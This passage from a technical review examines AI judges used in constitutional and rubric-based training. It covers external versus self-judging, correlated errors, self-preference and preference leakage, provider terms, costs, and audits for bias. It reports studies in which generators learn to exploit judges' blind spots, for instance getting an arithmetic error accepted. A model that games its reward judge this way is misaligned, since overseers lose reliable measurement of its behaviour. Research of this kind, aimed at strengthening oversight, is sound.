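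| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Frozen copy of the generator | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

Training raised the average by about 10 points whichever judge the researchers used. The best external judge added less than one point to that, and its score may be slightly inflated because a Qwen3-30B model also did the final marking. The Llama judge is stronger than the generator and comes from another family, but on average it did no better than the frozen copy.

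*QUBRIC* (2026) reports a similar test with much larger judges, changing only the judge that applied the rubrics. The three judges were models with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and a leading commercial model. Training with each judge produced models of comparable quality. The researchers conclude that a judge needs to apply a given rubric reliably and tell good answers from bad ones, and that its general capability matters less.

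This fits how rubrics work. A criterion such as "advises calling an ambulance" specifies what the judge should look for, so whoever wrote the rubric has already supplied much of the medical knowledge. The training method also helps because it compares answers to the same question, so a judge that is lenient towards every answer does little harm.

A broad constitutional principle gives the judge much less. "Be honest" doesn't tell it which claim in an answer is false.

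### Changing the judge without a rubric

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested judges that had no reference answer and had to work out the answer themselves. He trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward was the judge's confidence that the model's solution was correct.

One solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted shows what the generator learned to exploit. Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly works out 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41.

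Before training, Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80 percent of correct answers. He then measured

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share at the start) / (1 − share at the start)

With the 0.5-billion-parameter generator, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16 percent of wrong answers at the start and 47 percent later. That gives a fooled fraction of about 37 percent.

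The next table groups this generator's judges by their AUROC at the start, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The generator solved 33 percent of the test problems before training.

| Judge | Same family as the generator? | AUROC at the start | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Generator's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 0.74 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.76 | 83% | 11% |
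| OLMo-2-1B | No | 0.76 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.84 | 82% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.84 | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | No | 0.83 | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.89 | 37% | 33% |

More accurate judges limited the damage. Among judges of similar accuracy, external ones did not consistently do better or worse. Compared with the Qwen judges, the Llama judges resisted somewhat better and the OLMo judges slightly worse, but the judge that resisted best came from the generator's own family.

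However, even the best judge did not improve the model. Across all 12 combinations of generator and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter generator for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were limiting that model's improvement. The smaller generator did not detectably improve even with these rewards.

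Wang also asked whether a judge needs to be stronger than the generator, or just accurate. He cites Kenton and colleagues (2026), who argue that this kind of exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the generator. In one of his planned comparisons, a judge about six times the size of its generator was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more accurate judge about five times the size of a larger generator. This suggests that a judge's accuracy matters more than how much stronger it is than the generator, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two effects statistically.

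The experiment covers one task, with generators of up to 1.5 billion parameters and judges of up to 8 billion that answered without reasoning first. A current judge would easily catch the error in Randy's pictures. For a constitution, the relevant question is whether a judge catches errors near the limit of its ability.

### Where the results fall in the four cells

The table groups the main results by the judge's family and capability. The Llama judge has twice as many parameters as Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter generator, but it counts as equally capable because its AUROC (0.70) was close to that of the Qwen judge of the generator's size (0.68).

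| Study and measure | Same family, about equal | Same family, stronger | Another family, about equal | Another family, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: summaries preferred to the starting model's | 68% | 71% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues: HealthBench score | 44.5 | 45.3 and 45.9 | Not tested | 43.7 |
| Wang: mathematics accuracy after training (61% before) | 43% | 59% and 61% | 44% | Not tested |
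| Sharma and colleagues: gain in win rate after GPT-3.5's answers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Often over 10 points |

A stronger judge made a large difference in Wang's experiment, where the judge had to supply the knowledge itself. It made little difference when people's preferences were easy to satisfy or when a rubric supplied the knowledge. The only entry in the third column gives little support to the idea that a judge helps just by being external.

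That is far from the invented example, where missed errors dropped from 300 to 90. This may be because training rewards a generator for whatever its judge accepts, so it eventually learns to exploit an outside judge's blind spots too. The timing partly supports this explanation. The Llama judge's fooled fraction took about 34 training steps to reach 30 percent, against 17 for the equally accurate Qwen judge. But with the smaller generator, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge lasted no longer than the Qwen judge.

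An experiment can also assume that a stronger judge gives better results by using that judge to define success. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 either on its own grades or on those of the larger Claude Opus 4.5, and treats the performance reached with Opus's grades as the maximum possible. This is reasonable for studying how efficiently Haiku can learn Opus's standards, but it can't show whether those standards are right.

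### How accurate are strong judges?

A stronger judge helps only if it is better at judging, and general ability is an imperfect guide to that. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on 350 pairs of answers to knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. One answer in each pair is objectively correct, and judges see each pair in both orders. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), even strong models such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models, which score each answer separately, were right 59 to 64 percent of the time.

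GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors should do better on the same pairs. But it was already a popular judge when it scored this badly, so even widely used judges may be unreliable on difficult cases.

Scores on these benchmarks don't always predict how well training will go. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the popular RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder replacement, *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. They report that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use. The new benchmark has 1,865 cases. In most of them, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the judge has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25 percent. One of the benchmark's six parts covers safety,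 which makes it more relevant to a constitution than *JudgeBench*.

Part of the problem is that judges can't reliably mark answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. Krumdick and colleagues (2025) report this in *No Free Labels*, using answers labelled for correctness. One of their questions requires comparing the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership between companies. A judge without accounting knowledge can assess the writing in an answer but little else.

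A simple formula shows why average accuracy hides this. Suppose a judge could answer a share k of the questions itself. It marks answers to those questions correctly with probability a, and answers to the rest with probability u. Its overall accuracy is

ka + (1 − k)u

Suppose a judge can answer 60 percent of the questions (k = 0.6), and its verdicts are right 95 percent of the time on those (a = 0.95) and 55 percent of the time on the rest (u = 0.55). Its overall accuracy is then 79 percent. A stronger judge with k = 0.8 and the same a and u reaches 87 percent. But if the weaker judge marks its own answers, most of the wrong ones are to questions it can't answer, where its accuracy is 55 percent, only slightly better than chance.

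Krumdick and colleagues also found that a good reference answer can help more than a stronger judge. A judge given the right answer only has to compare two texts. In the invented example, the weaker judge would outperform the stronger one if it compared them correctly more than 87 percent of the time.

This fits the training results. Small judges did almost as well as large ones when they followed rubrics, which gave them something like a reference answer, but accuracy mattered a great deal for Wang's judges, which had no reference. A developer with a limited budget might therefore get better results by adding rulings on difficult cases to the constitution than by paying for a larger judge. This is harder for open-ended requests, where nobody can write the reference in advance.

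### Training a judge instead of buying a bigger one

Training a model to judge can also make it a stronger judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find faults in code. On programs with deliberately inserted bugs, CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than paid human reviewers, who spent a median of 50 minutes on the task. The reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's and to those written by people. McAleese and colleagues say that these reviewers don't represent the best that humans can do, and that some lacked the necessary background.

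The inserted bugs were not the critic's own mistakes, so this test doesn't show whether training removes a model's blind spots about its own code.

A judge's training can matter more than its size. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a model with 125 million parameters learned from human preferences and then labelled further answers. Although GPT-4 is much stronger in general, the small model's labels were more useful for training than those GPT-4 produced from a prompt alone. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* reports that fine-tuning also improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 14 percent on *JudgeBench*.

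A trained judge may still be easy to exploit. Wang cites a study by a different Huang and colleagues (2026), which found that generators could exploit even the more accurate math verifiers, especially after fine-tuning.

### The missing experiment on safety

No experiment discussed here isolates the judge's effect in constitutional self-critique. Such an experiment would keep the generator and the principles fixed, have the generator write all the revisions, and compare the four kinds of judge, with people assessing the results.

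The available safety experiments don't compare a model judging its own outputs with a stronger external judge. Lee and colleagues trained a model to be harmless, and people rated 88 percent of its answers as harmless, compared with 76 percent after RLHF and 64 percent before either kind of training. But they used only the large judge in this experiment, so nobody knows how the small one would have done. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trains two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for safety, using only external judges. The researchers suggest that a stronger second judge might catch more of the subtle harm that the main judge misses, but they did not test one. They also found that checkpoints from a single run often differed more than the experimental conditions did. With that much noise, an experiment would need many runs to detect a gap as small as the one between Lee and colleagues' two judges.

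*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) comes closest to comparing a self-judge with a stronger external one on safety. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is trained to judge its own answers, and after about 100 training steps it agrees with a strong external judge about 89 percent of the time. When the trained model picks from eight of its own answers, 98.2 percent of its choices are safe, compared with 99.4 percent when GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 86 times as large, picks instead.

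The self-judge did so well partly because it had learned from a stronger judge's verdicts. This supports using a strong judge during training and letting the small model judge itself afterwards, but it doesn't show that the small model could have reached the same standard alone. The 1.2-point gap also means that the self-judge lets through three times as many unsafe answers as the external judge, 18 in every 1,000 compared with 6.

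## What errors and costs does an external judge bring?

An external judge may still miss the errors the generator makes, and it may rate text that resembles its own more highly. Both problems are likely when the two models were trained on similar data, as most language models are.

Suppose a generator breaks a principle in 200 of every 1,000 answers, and the developer repairs each violation the judge reports. Judge A misses 15 percent of violations, whichever model committed them. Judge B is more accurate in general, but it shares this generator's blind spots.

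| Judge | Violations missed on a general benchmark | Violations missed in this generator's answers | Bad answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent | 15% | 15% | 30 in 1,000 (3%) |
| B, more accurate in general | 10% | 30% | 60 in 1,000 (6%) |

A developer who chose by benchmark score would pick B and end up with twice as many bad answers. These numbers are invented, and the result for real models depends on how much their errors overlap.

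### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on HELM and 349 on HuggingFace. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Every HELM question has three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

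Choosing a judge from another developer may not help much. In the HELM data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy had a much larger effect. By the researchers' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. In the HuggingFace data, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6, both more than the roughly 5 points for accuracy.

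Some of the overlap in models' errors is hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. Other overlap may occur because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, because good models will agree on answers that are wrongly marked as errors, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are.

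Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that independent models would reach:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

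Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would pick the same option if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. If both models are right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their similarity is about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and the maximum is 1.

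The researchers then had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark written answers from 39 models to hard exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this, since accurate models resemble good judges. But with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be higher for smaller judges. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71 percent of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41).

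Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. The comparison may be too strong, since shared blind spots could produce the same pattern without any preference. The researchers claim only a correlation, because proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

They also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, across 130 models and even when they compared only models from different developers. So replacing a mediocre external judge with an excellent one may add knowledge but lose some independence. The models in both studies are old by 2026 standards, and answering multiple-choice exams is very different from judging whether a reply is honest or kind.

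### A better answer can get a lower mark

Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In a hypothetical example, a judge answers 80 percent of questions correctly. Weaker models know only things the judge also knows, and stronger models know everything the judge knows and more. When the judge and the model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the same rate as on HELM.

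| Model's true accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 82% |
| 85% | 80% | 15% | 89% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 86% |
| 95% | 80% | 5% | 83% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, on questions with two options, a judge ranks all models more accurate than itself in exactly the reverse order. Each additional question such a model gets right is one the judge gets wrong, so the model loses the credit it would have received for making the same mistake as the judge.

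This is a worst case, because a judge normally reads the answer and may accept a sound argument it wouldn't have produced itself. But it is the case to worry about when a developer's newest model is better than any available judge.

### When the judge's own text is in the training data

An external judge can also be related to the generator through training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that grade student models trained on the judges' answers. The student picks up the judge's style, and the judge rates the student's answers more favorably as a result.

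The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, did the same with a Qwen model, and then had the three large models judge contests between the students. For each student in a pair, the leakage score is

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

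where the average covers the two teachers in the contest. The researchers then average over the two students. If GPT-4o picks its own student 62 percent of the time, and Gemini picks that same student 38 percent of the time, the score is 24 percent.

| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
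| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, so the result is less general than it first seems. Because the score isn't compared with an outside verdict, it shows that two judges disagree in a way that suggests bias, but not which one is wrong. Gemini's preferences may be unusual, or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each rates the other's student as highly as its own. If their preferences are that similar, they would be poor independent checks on each other, despite coming from different companies.

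Further tests used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, so small differences mean little, but the broad pattern makes sense.

| How the judge is related to the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| A close sibling of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the judge wrote them | 2.8% |
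| The judge only picked the better of two answers | 5.2% |

(The second row has two figures because the researchers tried it with the same prompts and with new ones.)

The judges could not tell which answers came from their own students. Their accuracy was between 30 and 53 percent on yes-or-no and two-way questions, where guessing should give about 50. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82 percent of the time, so the text does contain clues to which student wrote it. Many of those clues seem to be stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was also lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing, which suggests a problem for principles about tone.

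### If the external judge also writes the revisions

Suppose GPT-5 rewrites a small model's drafts to fit a constitution, the developer trains the small model on the rewrites, and GPT-5 then compares the result with a rival model. The judge is nominally external, but it is grading an imitation of its own writing, so Li and colleagues' first row applies. If the two models were equally good, a bias of that size would give the small model a win rate of about 62 percent when GPT-5 judges.

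The bias matters most in outcome tests like this one. In the comparison stage of Constitutional AI, a preference for the student's general style applies to both answers and mostly cancels out, though the judge may still pick whichever answer sounds more like one of its own revisions.

Using GPT-5 only to pick between the small model's own answers should cause much less leakage, judging by the drop from 23.6 to 5.2 percent. Having a model closely related to GPT-5 do the final grading would remove only part of the bias. A developer may also not know that the judge is related to the model it grades, since many open models learned from text that commercial models wrote. Leakage rose steadily with the share of such text in the training data, and the researchers found no level below which it vanished.

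### Family preference in judges that look at images

The most recent evidence on model families comes from models that take images as input. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. To separate preference from quality, they put every judge's scores on a common scale, which removes differences in general leniency, and then compared the 12 judges' scores for each model's captions, which controls for caption quality.

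Each of the 12 judges scored its own captions higher than the 12 judges did on average, with and without the human captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a pile of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges marked the caption down, but Gemini gave it a perfect score.

Four of the models are built on Qwen language models. Of the 12 scores these models gave each other, nine were above average, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four. One of the four, Molmo, comes from a different organisation than Qwen, so checking who made a judge would not have revealed the connection. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reused parts of its training data or of the data made by later LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suspect that this reuse explains the preference.

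They also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other, although the two models have no known common origin. The training data is secret, so nobody outside the companies can say why.

The study did not control for errors that a judge and a generator share. This matters little to a developer choosing a judge, because a bad caption gets through either way.

### The strongest model has no stronger judge

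A developer whose generator is the best model available has no stronger model to use as a judge. It can let the model judge itself, use a weaker external judge, or pay people to judge. The main hope for a weaker judge is that it could greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues calculated how large that reduction can be.

Say the developer wants to know what share of its model's answers comply with a principle. People label a small random sample, the judge labels a very large one, and the developer uses the overlap to correct the judge:

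estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the small one

If the judge passes 5 percent too many answers, the second term subtracts the 5 percent. The remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample, and it shrinks when the judge's verdicts track the human ones. With the best weighting of the human and machine labels, each human label is worth at most

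1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human verdicts and the judge's. The theorem says that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time but no more often than the model gets things right. Each human label is then worth at most two. A developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

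The proof assumes that every verdict is a pass or a fail, the answers are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased, and the method uses no information about the prompts beyond the verdicts. For judges that give graded scores, the researchers prove the same limit for the correction method above. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four.

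A judge that agrees with people 97 percent of the time can still be of little use. If a model complies 97 percent of the time, a judge that passes every answer reaches the same agreement, but its verdicts give the developer no information. The next table applies the formula to a judge that passes 97 percent of compliant answers and catches 85 percent of violations.

| Share of the generator's answers that comply | Judge's agreement with people | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
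|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.6% | 312 |
| 90% | 95.8% | 392 |
| 97% | 96.6% | 621 |
| 99% | 96.9% | 819 |

The judge is the same in every row. As the generator improves, agreement rises and the judge becomes less useful, because its false alarms start to outnumber the real violations. The theorem's condition holds in the last two rows, where the generator complies more often than the judge is right.

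The first two rows show that a judge can save more than half the labels when spotting a violation is easier than avoiding one, which is often the case, even if the judge is weaker than the generator overall. On the exam questions and chatbot contests that Dorner and colleagues tested, though, the judge nearly always saved less than half the labels, often far less, even when it was stronger than the generator. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, including how they differ between kinds of output.

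The theorem applies only to measuring a model. In training, a weaker external model can still teach a stronger one something. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 points on average. The gain was larger when the two models' errors differed more (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). However, the smaller models had already been trained on the tasks and started out 4 points more accurate than the larger ones. A frontier developer would have to find a model that is worse than its own overall but better at applying the principle in question.

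### Whose reading of the constitution?

A judge has to interpret the principles, and the student learns that interpretation. Judges from different developers often disagree about hard cases. For example, o3 passed the homeschool curriculum without evolution, and Claude failed it. A student trained on o3's labels learns to write that curriculum as asked, while one trained on Claude's labels learns to object. The developer's constitution is the same in both cases, so someone who reads it can't tell which behaviour to expect.

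Reinforcement learning can turn a judge's slight bias into a habit in the trained model, much as it produced the stock phrases of 2022. The bias may also spread further than the developer intends. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the judge's preference for certain answers persisted through a second generation of student models almost undiminished, but nobody has shown that interpretations of a principle are passed on in the same way.

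Self-judging also involves interpretation, and the generator's reading may be worse. But an external judge brings in decisions that another company made for its own products, and that company can change or withdraw the judge. Li and colleagues had to switch from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 partway through their project because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available when they tested the effect of style.

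### What the providers allow

The leading commercial models make attractive judges, but their providers restrict what customers may train with them. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model* allows customers to train models that don't compete with the company's own, such as tools for sorting content or summarising text, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. Anthropic's *K12 terms* forbid using the service to "train competing AI models" without its approval, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the same clause from Anthropic's commercial terms.

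OpenAI's *Services Agreement* likewise bars customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, except under a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms*, which are undated and may be older, list two exceptions. Customers may train models that classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute those models, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

A judge's verdicts are also model output, so a company that trains a general assistant on labels from GPT-5 or Claude has good reason to think these clauses apply. Constitutional training is harder to classify because the preference model only scores answers, which may make it a permitted classifier, but those scores are used to train a chatbot. The quoted clauses don't settle whether this is allowed, so a developer would need legal advice or the provider's permission. Using a judge only to test a finished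 model seems safer, although "develop" could cover testing if the results guide the next round of training.

A developer can avoid these terms by using its own model or an open-weight judge, which has its own licence.

### What the verdicts cost

The original Constitutional AI experiment used 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons. Suppose each comparison takes 1,500 tokens (word-pieces) of input, for the conversation, the principle and two answers, and 300 tokens of output for a short explanation and verdict. At illustrative prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the bill is

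- input: 182,831 × 1,500 × $4 / 1,000,000 ≈ $1,097
- output: 182,831 × 300 × $20 / 1,000,000 ≈ $1,097

or about $2,200 in total, 1.2 cents per comparison. For comparison, the researchers behind *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. At that rate the same comparisons would have cost about $7,300.

Using the judge to label a dataset once is cheap for any company that can afford to train a model, but other uses cost more.

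| Use of the judge, at the same prices | Number of verdicts | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label the comparisons once | 182,831 | $2,200 |
| The same, with 3,000 tokens of output for reasoning | 182,831 | $12,100 |
| The same as the first row, plus a 30,000-token constitution in every prompt | 182,831 | $24,100 |
| Score every answer during reinforcement learning | 1,024,000 | $12,300 |
| The same, with ten criteria in separate requests | 10,240,000 | $123,000 |

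The last two rows are calculated for 1,000 training steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The third row excludes any discount for sending the same text repeatedly, which could reduce the figure a lot.

Constitutional AI keeps judging costs down because the judge labels the comparisons once, and a preference model then supplies the reward during training. However, the preference model gets no labels from the judge for the new kinds of answer that training produces. A judge that scores throughout training can evaluate those answers, but the developer pays again for every run, including the failed ones. Self-judging also costs money because the developer's own hardware has to produce the verdicts, though a small generator is usually much cheaper to run than a leading commercial model.

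Cost still limits research on judges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used three commercial judges and stopped testing a fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, because it was too expensive.

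## How can a developer measure and reduce the bias?

Published estimates of self-preference vary too much between models and tasks for a developer to rely on one for its own judge and constitution. The developer can measure the bias directly by having the judge grade answers already known to break a principle. Every pass is then an error, and the developer can check whether the judge makes this error more often on answers it wrote itself.

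### An audit with known violations

Take the principle against helping with crimes, and suppose the same model acts as generator and judge.

1. Run the model and several other models on the same red-team prompts.
2. Have people label the answers, or a program if the principle allows it. Keep the prompts on which both the judge and another model broke the principle.
3. From each of these prompts, take one violating answer by the judge and one by another model.
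4. Show the judge each answer in a new conversation, without the author's name, using the instructions that the developer normally uses.
5. Compare the share of its own violations that the judge passes with the share of the others' violations that it passes.

A judge that passes 12 percent of its own violations and 12 percent of others' is lenient, but not biased towards itself. If it passes 18 percent of its own and 12 percent of others', it may be favouring its own text.

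A panel of models is a poor substitute for the labels in step 2. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had three models vote on which of two news summaries was better, then compared the votes with human opinions. People agreed with the panel 80.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43.8 percent of the time when the judge had picked its own summary and the panel had picked the other one. So more than half of the apparent cases of bias were not bias by the human standard.

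Human labels can also be wrong. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models about harmful intent, and found two recurring human mistakes. Annotators filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of checking it against the rule they were given, or they reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. Asking annotators about one principle at a time should prevent the first mistake.

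The choice of comparison models can also change the result. On medical answers, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards all unrelated models, and then only towards unrelated models of similar quality. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so it seemed hard on itself in the first comparison but lenient in the second. Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5 favoured itself in both comparisons (1.54 and 1.38). The comparison models in an audit should therefore be about as capable as the generator, and their answers should contain similar faults if possible.

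As a further check, the developer can collect a few hundred verdicts from a judge in another model family. If that judge also passes 18 percent of one set and 12 percent of the other, the generator's violations are probably harder to spot. If it passes 12 percent of both, the difference comes from the self-judge and could be self-preference or a shared blind spot. Either is a reason not to let the model judge itself on this principle.

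### How many answers does the audit need?

Developers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none. For pass rates p₁ and p₂, the number of violating answers needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 18 and 12 percent, this gives 7.85 × (0.1476 + 0.1056) / 0.0036, or about 550. The table applies the same formula to other differences.

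| Own violations passed | Others' violations passed | Answers needed in each group | Chance of detection with 200 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 77 | Over 99% |
| 24% | 12% | 157 | 88% |
| 18% | 12% | 552 | 39% |
| 15% | 12% | 2,033 | 14% |

With 200 answers in each group, an audit would miss a 6-point bias more often than it would find it. If the observed rates were exactly 18 and 12 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 13 points, so the developer couldn't rule out that the judge was fair. GPT-5's interval on IFEval is an extreme case, very wide because it is based on just 32 failures.

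The formula treats the two groups as independent, but this audit takes both answers from the same prompts. On some prompts, the judge may miss violations no matter who wrote the answer. If so, a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the prompts where the two verdicts differ, needs fewer prompts than the formula gives. For example, if the judge passes both answers on 8 percent of prompts, about 300 pairs are enough to detect the same 6-point difference.

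Finding the violations may be harder than judging them. Suppose a well-behaved model breaks the principle on 5 percent of red-team prompts, and the comparison model also fails on half of those. The developer then needs 22,000 prompts to get 550 pairs. Several answers to the same prompt add less information than answers to different prompts, because a judge that misses a violation in one answer will probably miss it in a similar one.

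Testing a constitution with 16 principles one principle at a time takes 16 such sets. If each test has a 5 percent false alarm rate, a perfectly fair judge would fail at least one of them 56 percent of the time. It is more practical to pool the principles for an overall verdict and audit separately only the few where a missed violation would do the most harm.

### When both answers comply

An audit of violations misses a judge that favours its own answers only when two answers are equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias without human labels. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones,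 seeing each pair in both orders.

Their measure is

bias = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (the same share for an arbitrary other model's answer)

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3 percent of the time, against a baseline of 42.2 percent, a bias of −23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed little bias either way.

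Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, cannot remove general preferences for length or style, though they say it does. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that change when the order changes, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

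The measure is still useful, because such a judge would skew comparisons towards its own text whatever the reason. The measure also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly identifying which answers are equal. Three human experts agreed with that classification about 80 percent of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

### What the remedies cost and where researchers tested them

The cheapest remedies change only how the developer presents the answer to the judge, while the most expensive require people.

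| Remedy | Extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Judging in a new conversation | Almost none | Code, and risky actions such as leaking documents |
| Rewording the answer first | One rewrite per answer | Pairs in which one answer is objectively better |
| Choosing on one quality at a time | Longer prompts and replies | Everyday instructions |
| A panel from several model families | Three to five times as many verdicts | Checkable instructions and programs |
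| Recalibrating scores towards a consensus | A panel during setup, then extra processing | General chat prompts |
| Changing the judge's internal activations | Access to the model's weights | News summaries |
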